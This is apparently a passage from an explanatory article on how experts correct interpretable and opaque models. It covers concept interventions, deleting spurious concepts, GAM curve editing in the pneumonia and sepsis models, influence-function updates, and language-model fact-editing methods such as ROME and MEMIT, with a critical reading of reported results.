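The results depended heavily on the exact procedure. An increase four times as large lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.3 percent. Replacing all the concept values with the yes-or-no labels, which is closest to what Koh and colleagues did, lowered it to 49.4 percent. The researchers explain that the replacement discards the strength of each value, gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, and treats every concept the labels missed as absent. The mild increase avoids these problems, but it raises values that were already high, so it isn't much like a person correcting a mistake.

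A bigger concern is that the labels may have given away the right answer. An object detector had searched each training image only for concepts that a language model had listed for that image's true class. If the researchers labeled the test images in the same way, as seems likely, every concept they raised came from the correct class's list. In another experiment in the paper, the model ignored all concepts that the detector hadn't been asked to look for, and accuracy rose from 81.9 to 86.5 percent, although nobody had corrected any values. Most of the reported gain could therefore come from knowing which class's list to use.

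As a control, the researchers shuffled which concepts the labels referred to, keeping the number of labels per image the same, and accuracy fell slightly to 81.1 percent. So it matters which concepts the intervention raises. But shuffled labels no longer indicate the true class, so the control can't separate the benefit of correct concepts from the benefit of a hint about the answer.

The system in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed concept list. An image-language model describes each picture in several captions, a program removes any class names, and a text classifier picks the class from the captions alone. A person can intervene by rewriting a caption. To find each class's most important phrases, the researchers deleted a phrase from the training captions and measured how much the classifier's score for the class dropped.

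They then took the test images from the 20 classes with the most errors and added the top phrase for the correct class to every caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 55.5 percent on birds, from 60.6 to 72.8 percent on flowers and from 62.3 to 75.2 percent on everyday photos.

These figures confirm that the classifier responds to the words in a caption. But the researchers chose each phrase to raise the score of the right class, and inserted it without checking whether the picture showed the feature. Choosing a phrase this way requires knowing the right class, and an expert who knows it doesn't need the model. It's surprising that even with this help, 44.5 percent of the bird images were still misclassified. In a fairer test, someone who doesn't know the class would correct the captions by looking at the pictures.

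### When the correction is wrong

People also make mistakes, and some tests simulate them. In *REC-CBM*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model that grades students' written answers using seven or eight concepts from a scoring guide, such as factual correctness and clarity. They replaced the concept values with true, random or deliberately wrong labels. The table shows the approximate percentage of correct grades. In the last two columns, they replaced four concepts for short answers and all concepts for the other tasks.

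| Task | No change | True labels | Random labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70 | 75 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Essays | 64 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Reading comprehension | 72 | 75 | 28 | 28 |

The wrong edits are informative because they give no hint about the right grade. They lowered accuracy by more than 30 points, which is good evidence that the grade depends on the concepts.

The small gain from true labels is harder to interpret because the program began with the concepts the model was most confident about, which were probably the least likely to be wrong. A true label often left these values unchanged, while a deliberately wrong one always changed them. A teacher would do better to start with the values the model was unsure about, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

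The model also limits the effect of a correction. It treats every concept value as a noisy measurement and shrinks it before computing the grade. With only one concept, its formula comes down to

$$\mu = \frac{s}{1 + \omega\sigma^2}$$

where $s$ is the value read from the student's answer, $\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise in that reading, $\omega$ is larger the closer true values usually lie to zero, and $\mu$ is the value used for the grade. In one example, the model roughly halved every value. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it does the same to a teacher's correction. If the teacher's judgment is reliable, it would make more sense to set $\sigma^2$ to zero for that concept, so that the value passes through unchanged.

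Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80 percent of the time. With the concepts of the true robot rule, the model's accuracy rose from 84.5 to 88.6 percent when the expert could correct one concept per robot, but only to 86.0 percent when the expert corrected all the uncertain concepts. Past a certain point, an expert who is wrong a fifth of the time probably replaces too many values that the detector had right.

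The researchers also had a language model make the corrections by looking at the images. It too was right about 80 percent of the time, but prediction accuracy fell slightly from where it started, to 83.9 percent with one correction. Over both human-made concept lists, the expert achieved 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model 11 percent. Most of the language model's mistakes were about the robots' knees, where both it and the detector could only guess. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers for that one concept, the gains swapped as well. A corrector's overall accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the concepts the detector gets wrong.

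### Which concept to check first

Checking all 112 attributes of a bird would take longer than identifying it. A person with time for only a few needs to know which are worth checking.

The simplest rule is to start with the concept that has the largest weight. In the arthritis model, this is always the joint space, even when the detector is nearly certain of its reading. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, object that this rule ignores how wrong each value is. They propose choosing the concept with the largest potential gain, which depends on how strongly the concept affects the output and how far its value is from the truth.

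Their derivation starts from a misclassified image whose true class is known. A doctor knows neither the class nor the true concept values, but can use the detector's own uncertainty instead. Suppose a concept has weight $w$ and the detector's value $c$ is a reliable probability. After the check, the value will be 1 with probability $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the average size of the change in the score is

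$$c \times |w|(1 - c) + (1 - c) \times |w|c = 2|w|\,c(1 - c)$$

For the patient above, this gives 0.80 for the joint space, 0.72 for the spurs and 0 for the tag. The joint space is only slightly more worth checking than the spurs, although its weight is much larger. If the detector had given the joint space a value of 0.02, its figure would be 0.10, and the doctor should check the spurs first.

The rule fails when the detector is confidently wrong. If it gives $s = 0.02$ for a knee with obvious spurs, the expected change is only 0.06, and the concept goes near the bottom of the list. People then check the most misleading errors last, so it seems sensible to also check a few confident values at random.

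A person also has to decide which cases to look at. Zhang and colleagues give each class a list of concepts that should be present and compare an image's concept values with every list. The model returns all classes whose lists are close enough. They set the threshold on separate data so that the returned classes include the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95 percent, provided that new images resemble that data. An image is ambiguous if the model returns several classes and unusual if it returns none, and in either case a person should look more closely.

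Skirzyński and colleagues measured whether such checks are worth the effort, using their Sudoku task. The model decides a board only if it is confident enough to keep 99 percent of its decisions right, and otherwise asks a person to check some of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. They subtract the cost of checking from the benefit:

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{average share of concepts checked}$$

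With clear images, the model saved 79.8 percent of the work without any checks and 81.9 percent when a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board. When the person checked all 27 concepts, the model decided more boards but saved 74.5 percent of the work. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Checking helped more clearly with blurred images, where up to three checks per uncertain board raised the work saved from 58.8 to 66.6 percent. Checking all 27 concepts brought no further gain.

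An ordinary network, which has no concepts to check, could decide only 2.6 percent of the clear boards at this level of accuracy. The task suits concept models unusually well because a board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts hold. Few medical diagnoses have this structure, but checking whether a form is complete does, and the researchers expect similar results there.

### Concepts that belong together

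In a standard bottleneck model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Yet bone spurs and a narrowed joint space often occur together, so a patient with confirmed spurs is also more likely to have narrowing. If the doctor only sets $s$ to 1, the arthritis score becomes 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77. Suppose that, among patients like this one, confirmed spurs raise the chance of narrowing from 0.2 to 0.4. Updating $n$ as well would raise the score to 1.7 and the probability to 0.85.

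The covariance formula that Marcou and colleagues use to update unnamed units can also update named concepts. One correction can then fix several concepts, which helps when checking is expensive. But a mistaken correction also spreads to other concepts, and even a correct one can cause an error if the patient has spurs but a normal joint space. A program should at least not change any value that the doctor has already checked.

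Some concepts are logically connected. If a photo shows no animal, it shows no dog, but in most concept models a person can set "animal" to zero and leave "dog" high. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses an image-text model that arranges concepts by how general they are. Each concept has a cone-shaped region that should contain the more specific concepts under it. When a person switches off "animal", the program also switches off every concept inside its cone.

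The cones only approximate the true hierarchy. Uyterlinde and colleagues found that a fixed boundary didn't work for both general and specific concepts, so they adjusted it using 10,000 pairs of words from WordNet, a dictionary that records which terms are kinds of others. The correlation behind this adjustment was 0.73, so a correction will probably miss some descendants and switch off some unrelated concepts. A person should be able to see which concepts a correction affects before accepting it. The procedure correctly switches off concepts only from general to specific, because a photo without a dog may still show another animal, such as a cat.

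### Whether people notice the errors

All these tests assume that someone notices the wrong value. The best-known evidence on this comes from simpler models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its inputs and prediction. The model used either two or eight features, and all versions gave the same predictions.

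People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting what the model would do, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when that would have helped. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were less able to correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them, so they overlooked how odd the apartment was.

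This result may not carry over fully to concept models. The apartment's features were correct, and participants had to realize that the model's formula didn't suit that apartment. A radiologist checking "bone spurs: 0.4" against an x-ray has an easier and more familiar task. The participants also weren't experts in property prices. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that people will catch a model's errors if they can see how it works. A doctor looking at ten concept values, ten weights and an x-ray has more to take in than someone pricing an apartment from two features.

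Recent user studies of concept models often measure which explanations people prefer. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, participants saw 100 photos, each with its correct label and the five concepts that contributed most, and compared the explanations with those of another method. They found the explanations from the version trained on ImageNet more relevant in 65 percent of cases and more informative in 67 percent. But people can prefer an explanation without being able to use it to find a mistake, and these participants had no reason to look for one because they already had the correct label.

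A direct test would give one group of radiologists x-rays and a model's concept values, some of them wrong, without telling them which. A second group would see only the model's answer, and a third only the x-ray. The comparison would have to measure the errors people introduce, the errors they fix and the time they take. None of the intervention experiments described here did this, so their gains are better read as estimates of what accurate corrections could achieve than of what doctors or teachers would achieve in practice.

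## Correcting the model itself

An intervention on the scanner tag corrects only one prediction. To correct them all in the arthritis model without a side channel, the hospital can lower the tag's weight from 1.2 to 0:

$$z = -2 + 2.5n + 1.5s + 0 \times t$$

For the patient with $n = 0.2$, $s = 0.4$ and $t = 1$, the score falls from 0.3 to −0.9 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.29. The scores of all other tagged x-rays also fall by 1.2, and those of untagged x-rays don't change.

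### The argument for easier correction

The argument that gray-box models are easier to correct depends on four claims. All four hold for this edit, but each can fail for other edits.

The editor can locate the fault because the tag's influence is a single named weight. This works only for concepts on the list. If the hospital had left the tag off the list, the detector might still have raised its spur value a little on tagged x-rays, and the editor would have found no weight for the tag.

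*An editor can calculate the effect of a change before making it.* The loss of 1.2 points, for example, can be worked out on paper. But leakage makes such calculations misleading. In the earlier example of 100 knees with bone spurs, small differences in the spur value revealed which cases were severe. Deleting the concept would lower the model's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, though an editor going by its name would expect no loss, since every knee has spurs.

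One change to the model affects all relevant cases. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) makes this point about networks whose concepts are typical image patches, where marking one patch as misleading replaces several corrections to single images. But a side channel lets the same information reach the output another way. In the version of the arthritis model where the opaque part adds 0.8, deleting the tag's weight lowers the score from 1.1 to −0.1 and the probability only from 0.75 to 0.48. If the 0.8 comes entirely from the tag, 40 percent of the tag's influence remains after the edit.

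Anyone can check the correction by reading the new weight and rerunning old x-rays to see which predictions changed. This confirms that the label predictor is right, but the detector may still be wrong. Suppose it scores a fully narrowed joint space as 0.2 instead of 1 on blurry images. Raising the weight from 2.5 to 12.5 would give those knees the correct 2.5 points, but a fully narrowed knee that the detector scored correctly would then get 12.5. The detector itself has to be fixed, which probably requires new labeled x-rays and more training.

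*Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Gray-box Models* (2021) also distinguishes faults in the concepts from faults in how a model combines them, and notes that they need different kinds of correction. An editor should therefore compare some concept values with the x-rays before changing any weights.

### Deleting concepts from image classifiers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested edits to their post-hoc models using MetaShift, a collection of photos grouped by what else appears in them. In one of ten scenarios, every training photo of a table also showed a dog, but no test photo of a table did. They knew that "dog" was the spurious concept, so they set its weight for the class "table" to zero.

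Deleting a large weight leaves the class with lower scores than competing classes. A second version of the edit therefore scales up the remaining positive weights to restore the original total of the positive weights. If the weights were 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood", the edit deletes the 3 and doubles the other two. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model further on photos like those in the test. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

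| Model | Unedited | Concept deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| With remainder | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Deleting and rescaling achieved almost half the gain of further training, without any new photos. The edit helped less in the models with a remainder, which could still carry information about the dog.

Someone editing a real model has to find the spurious concept first. In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete, without being told the model's accuracy. They deleted between three and four concepts per scenario and took about 34 seconds.

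When users deleted concepts, average accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0 to 71.9 percent. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4 percent, so the users' judgment mattered. A program that used the test photos to pick the best deletions reached 74.0 percent, and further training reached 82.4 percent. All 30 users improved their models on average across the scenarios, but only eight did so in every scenario. Including the remainder made little difference this time, as accuracy then rose from 64.2 to 73.6 percent.

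These are good results for half a minute's work, but the figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits caused mistakes in other classes. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) repeated the MetaShift test in six settings and measured accuracy over all classes. The accuracy of a linear concept model that used about ten concepts per decision fell from roughly 85 to 78 percent when the researchers switched off the spurious concepts without retraining.

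### Why deletion can backfire

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) argues that deleting a concept may not be enough, because other concepts may carry part of the same information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that little useful is left without it.

Six people removed concepts from two kinds of model, the post-hoc model and PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches. Besides MetaShift, the study used Waterbirds, a set of photos in which the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of photos it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

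| Model and data | Original | Concepts removed | Ordinary retraining | Targeted retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net a little but made the post-hoc model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this is because the post-hoc model had only 10 to 30 concepts and PIP-Net had 100 to 200, so PIP-Net had more remaining concepts to use. The results don't directly contradict those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, because their users deleted a concept for only one class, while here it was removed for the whole task.

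Ordinary retraining on the same biased photos brought the shortcut back. After people removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the retrained model used "water" to recognize waterbirds. For landbirds, it used "bamboo" in place of "forest" and "tree".

Targeted retraining uses the removed concepts to find out which photos teach the shortcut. The program records how strongly each training photo shows those concepts, and makes a second copy of these records with the class labels shuffled. In the copy, background and bird no longer go together. It then trains a small classifier to tell the copy from the original. If the classifier gives a photo's combination of background and label a probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled copy, the photo gets the weight

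$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the original data, so it might get $\eta = 0.2$ and a weight of 0.25. A waterbird on grass might get $\eta = 0.8$ and a weight of 4. The program also blends pictures of the removed concepts into some typical photos without changing their labels. For example, it might blend bamboo into a photo of a waterbird on water. The model then retrains on the weighted photos.

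This gave the best result of the four in every row, but the post-hoc model's results on Waterbirds varied widely between sessions. The correction can also reduce accuracy elsewhere. When a language model chose the concepts to remove from a classifier of celebrity photos, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7 to 51.3 percent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. Enouen and Galhotra warn that wrong feedback can undo the gains.

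### The pneumonia model

A model is easier to edit when all of it is readable. In the best-known case, a model of pneumonia deaths predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the problem was discovered.

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk, and the networks had surely learned the same pattern.

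The researchers knew they could fix this in a network by removing the asthma feature or training without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, although it too had learned that asthma lowers risk, because they could simply change the weight.

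Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model that also had ten terms for pairs of features. They trained and tested it on data from 14,199 patients, with 46 features each. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque ensemble of decision trees. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the original project. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also received earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or redraw both terms if further investigation confirmed it.

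The worry about unknown faults was therefore justified, and reading the model was a practical way to find some of them. Finding hidden faults is probably a better argument for transparency than ease of repair, since the asthma problem could have been repaired in a network too.

Deleting a term can shift the whole model's predictions unless the term's average contribution is zero, so Caruana and colleagues center every term. Suppose a quarter of the x-rays in the arthritis data have a tag, so the tag adds 0.3 to the score on average. Centering rewrites $1.2t$ as $1.2(t - 0.25)$ and raises the constant from −2 to −1.7, which changes no prediction. Deleting the centered term then lowers the score of tagged x-rays by 0.9 and raises the score of untagged ones by 0.3, so the average stays the same. The patient's probability falls to 0.35. Without centering, it would fall to 0.29, and the edited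 model would flag fewer knees overall.

Removing a feature and retraining is riskier than editing the finished curve. Caruana and colleagues point out that the remaining curves then change, because features are correlated. If they dropped asthma from the data, the model could recover part of the pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 features.

### Redrawing a curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit a model's curves with a mouse, which used to require writing code. The tool plots one feature's curve at a time. The user can select part of the curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, draw a straight line across it or delete its effect.

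Another option forces the selected stretch to keep rising. The tool divides the feature into narrow ranges, where range $b$ contains $n_b$ patients and has a score of $f_b$. It then finds new scores $h_b$ that minimize

$$\sum_b n_b (h_b - f_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_1 \le h_2 \le h_3 \le \dots$$

Suppose three neighboring ranges have scores of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, with 30 patients in the second range and 10 in the third. The tool leaves the 0.9 alone and replaces the other two with their weighted average, 1.075. This removes the dip while changing the curve as little as possible.

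The tool also has safeguards. One panel recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit for everyone, for the people in the selected stretch or for a chosen group such as women. Another shows which other features are unusually common among the people affected. A third records every edit with a comment, so that users can undo it or explain it later. Users must confirm each edit before saving the model.

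Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, so the model assigned asthma patients an average risk. They call this conservative, since the true risk without intensive care may be above average. The model's risk curve for age also dropped sharply after 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The data included few people that old, and the physicians feared that the drop would deprive these patients of care, so the team raised the curve to match slightly younger patients. This edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 people, a disproportionate number of them women, and the model now wrongly classified two of the 28 as high-risk.

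A second model, trained on data from 26,564 young patients, predicted which children should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its temperature curve dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't make children with a high fever look healthier than they were. Wang and colleagues reported that a large hospital would use an adapted version of the edited model.

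They also tested the tool with seven data scientists, who edited a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On a scale of 1 to 7, the data scientists gave it 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7 for enjoyment. All seven already worked with additive models and had volunteered through the website of a software library for such models, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most. The study measured whether people liked editing and could do it, but not whether their edits made the model better.

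These models are white boxes, so an editor has no detector or side channel to worry about.

### Updating a concept model without full retraining

Sometimes the training data needs to change. A radiologist may have labeled spurs wrongly, or a patient may want their x-ray deleted. The simplest solution is to change the data and retrain the model, but that takes hours. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates what the retrained model would look like and changes the existing one to match. The method handles corrected concept labels, removed concepts and deleted training examples.

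It relies on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a fitted model depends on each example. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the model's parameters $\theta$ balance out. Removing example $m$ upsets this balance, and the new parameters are approximately

$$\hat{\theta}_{-m} \approx \hat{\theta} + H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_m; \hat{\theta})$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z_m; \hat{\theta})$ is the gradient of the example's loss, which shows how the loss changes as the parameters change. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss over all the examples, which measures how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values.

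A simple model has one parameter, the average of the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The average minimizes the sum of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, which gives $\hat{\theta} = 5$. For the number 9, the gradient is $5 - 9 = -4$, and $H$ is 3. The formula estimates the average without the 9 as $5 - 4/3 \approx 3.67$, but the true average is 3. The estimate is rough because the 9 is a third of the data, and it would be much closer for one x-ray among thousands.

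A concept bottleneck model needs two such updates, first to the detector and then to the label predictor, because the detector's new values change the predictor's input. Removing a concept leaves the new model with fewer parameters than the old one, so the formula can't be used to compare them. Hu and colleagues instead keep the concept's place in the model and fix its value at zero. With a linear label predictor, this gives the same output as removing the concept. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same step.

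For large networks, $H$ is slow to calculate and may have no usable inverse, so the faster version of the method replaces it with an approximation. The table compares that version with full retraining on the knee and bird data. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Edit | Data | F1, retrained | F1, edited | Minutes, retrained | Minutes, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Knees | 0.883 | 0.881 | 297.8 | 2.4 |
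| One concept removed | Knees | 0.845 | 0.840 | 258.8 | 2.4 |
| Examples deleted | Knees | 0.881 | 0.880 | 319.4 | 2.5 |
| Concept labels | Birds | 0.797 | 0.796 | 85.6 | 0.7 |
| Ten concepts removed | Birds | 0.781 | 0.779 | 87.2 | 0.6 |
| Examples deleted | Birds | 0.784 | 0.783 | 86.2 | 0.7 |

The edited models scored almost as well as the retrained ones, and editing took less than 1 percent of the time that retraining did. Hu and colleagues write that their method takes 22 to 30 percent of the time, which doesn't match their own measurements.

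Deleting an example should also remove its traces. Attackers can sometimes tell whether a model was trained on a particular photo, for instance because the model gives an unusually confident prediction for it. Hu and colleagues tested this on 200 training photos of birds and 200 others. The average score was 0.0635 for the training photos and 0.0495 for the others. After the edit deleted the training photos, their average score fell to 0.0521. That removes about four fifths of the difference, which may not satisfy someone with a legal right to complete deletion.

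The researchers chose the concepts and examples at random, so the experiments measure how well the method imitates retraining, not whether it removes a shortcut from a model. If ordinary retraining lets the model relearn the shortcut through other concepts, as it did with "water" and "bamboo", a faster imitation will probably do the same. The method seems best suited to frequent small corrections of the data, and less so to removing a shortcut like the scanner tag.

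Unlike interventions, these edits can also improve the detector. If doctors keep correcting the same concept, the hospital can add the corrected x-rays to the training data and update the model in minutes.

### When the edit is wrong

An expert can also delete a pattern that is real. In the sepsis model, the risk curve for breathing rate rose, leveled off and rose again, with small dips along the way. Drawing a straight line across this stretch would have removed both the dips and the flat part. The physician recognized that the flat part reflected children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The team therefore used the tool that only keeps the curve from falling, which left most of the flat part intact. An editor without this knowledge could easily have chosen the straight line.

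Experts can also disagree. In the loan model, people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, because people without debt may have no experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway. One expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant kept the pattern, and another wanted to ask a finance expert first. One data scientist worried about the tool because "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

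Ordinary test data often can't settle such disputes. The pneumonia patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma patients among them also died less often. A model that predicts a higher risk for asthma patients will probably score slightly worse on this test, even if it is safer for deciding whom to admit. To find out how asthma patients fare without intensive care, doctors would have to withhold it from some of them, which would be unethical.

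Whether an edit is right also depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually receive, and the low risk for asthma is accurate for that purpose. The relative harm of different mistakes matters too. For sepsis, the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases and raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings are probably measurement errors. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

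Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't stop people from adding bias or manipulating a model on purpose. A hospital could reduce the risk by keeping the unedited model, running both versions on new patients and having a second doctor review the cases where they disagree. With a readable model, this review can be quick. The edit to the age curve above 100 affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, so a second doctor could have reviewed them all.

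## How opaque networks are corrected

Suppose the hospital had trained an ordinary network on its knee x-rays, with no concept layer. The scanner tag would still raise the prediction, but no named weight would show it. The staff could find this by painting over the tag on some x-rays and comparing the predictions. To correct it, they could train the network further, change particular weights, or alter the numbers the network computes while it runs.

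The measures of editability from the start of this article also apply to these corrections. Researchers who edit language models measure an edit's reliability (whether it succeeds on the edited case), generalization (whether it extends to rephrased questions), portability (whether it extends to conclusions that follow from the new fact) and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same).

### Training the network further

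Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each step moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss on those examples, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

The hospital could copy each x-ray, paint over the tag in the copy, and train the network to give both versions the same grade. This wouldn't require finding where the network represents the tag. Fine-tuning can also repair faults that no concept weight controls, such as misreading the joint space on blurry images. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues corrected models that had learned to associate tables with dogs, further training on suitable photos worked better than deleting the "dog" concept.

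The drawback is that $L_{\text{new}}$ covers only the new examples. The same weights also produce every other output, and nothing in the formula protects those outputs. Engineers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting. They reduce it by mixing in old examples, taking smaller steps or restricting which weights can change. A popular restriction, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

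$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536. Training therefore takes fewer resources, but the addition acts on every input that passes through the layer, so it can still have many side effects.

### Editing a stored fact

Retraining a language model to update one fact, such as the name of a company's director, seems wasteful. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced a more targeted method, ROME. The researchers first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave it a sentence about a subject such as the Space Needle and added noise to the numbers representing the name until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the model's original internal values one location at a time. Restoring the values in certain middle layers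 often brought the answer back.

ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of those layers as a lookup table. A vector $k$ stands for the subject, and $Wk$ contains information about it that later layers use. The method calculates a vector $v^*$ that leads to the new answer, then changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $v^*$. The simplest such change is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

This also shifts the output for any other vector $q$ by $(k \cdot q)/(k \cdot k)$ times the edit. With $k = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, the output for $q$ shifts 60 percent as much as the output for $k$. ROME uses a refined formula that keeps this shift small for vectors common in ordinary text. Its 2023 successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

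Locating a fact turned out to be a poor guide to editing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that how strongly the tracing experiment pointed to a layer was almost unrelated to how well an edit in that layer worked. Edits could often change a fact in layers where tracing hadn't located it. In a concept model with a linear label predictor, by contrast, the weight that shows the tag's influence is also the weight to change.

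### Edits in realistic use

Early papers on model editing reported near-perfect results. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that language models had answered wrongly. After editing, Llama-2 answered only 38.5 percent of these questions correctly on average, compared with about 96 percent in the usual tests.

Most of the difference came from how the usual tests work. When a model generates the second word of an answer, the test program feeds it the correct first word, even if the model wrote something else. The program also cuts the answer off at the length of the right one, which hides errors such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" where the right answer was "April 1st". In one comparison on Llama-3, letting the answers run to their natural end lowered ROME's success from 95 to 48 percent and that of fine-tuning from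 100 to 20 percent. The drop was smaller when the question included instructions, with ROME falling from the high seventies to 56 percent and fine-tuning from the high seventies to 53 percent.

A model in use would need many corrections over time, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. The table shows their results for Llama-2 in percent. WISE and GRACE store new facts in added memory modules, and the other methods change existing weights.

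| Method | Success, single edits | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated questions after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| ROME | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |

Fine-tuning, the oldest method, kept the most edits but ruined most unrelated answers. GRACE protected unrelated answers but hardly changed the ones it was supposed to correct. Over three models, fine-tuning averaged 40.5 percent after 1,000 edits. The paper gives an average of 9.3 percent for the other methods, but its figures produce that number only when fine-tuning is included. Without it, the average is about 3 percent.

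Results also depend on whether edits are made together or one at a time. MEMIT did best when it inserted all the facts in a single batch, though no method reached 30 percent for 1,000 edits in these batch tests on Llama-3. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that batch editing remains effective after 10,000 edits on a standard set of invented facts, while editing one fact at a time is far less effective. It proposes a sequential method that produces the same model as one large batch. This would remove the disadvantage of making edits one at a time, but not the weaknesses that batch editing has in realistic use.

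### Why small edits can do wide damage

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. A layer's activations, the numbers it computes for an input, vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let $\sigma_k / \sqrt{n}$ be the typical size of the activations along direction $k$ over $n$ inputs, and let $c_k$ be the change an edit causes along it. The relative change is

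$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

If an edit adds 0.1 in two directions whose typical sizes are 10 and 0.01, it changes the first by 1 percent and the second by 1,000 percent. These changes can accumulate over repeated edits. Larger relative changes correlated with lower success for MEMIT and ROME, but only weakly for AlphaEdit, a newer method. Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and note that a large relative change doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

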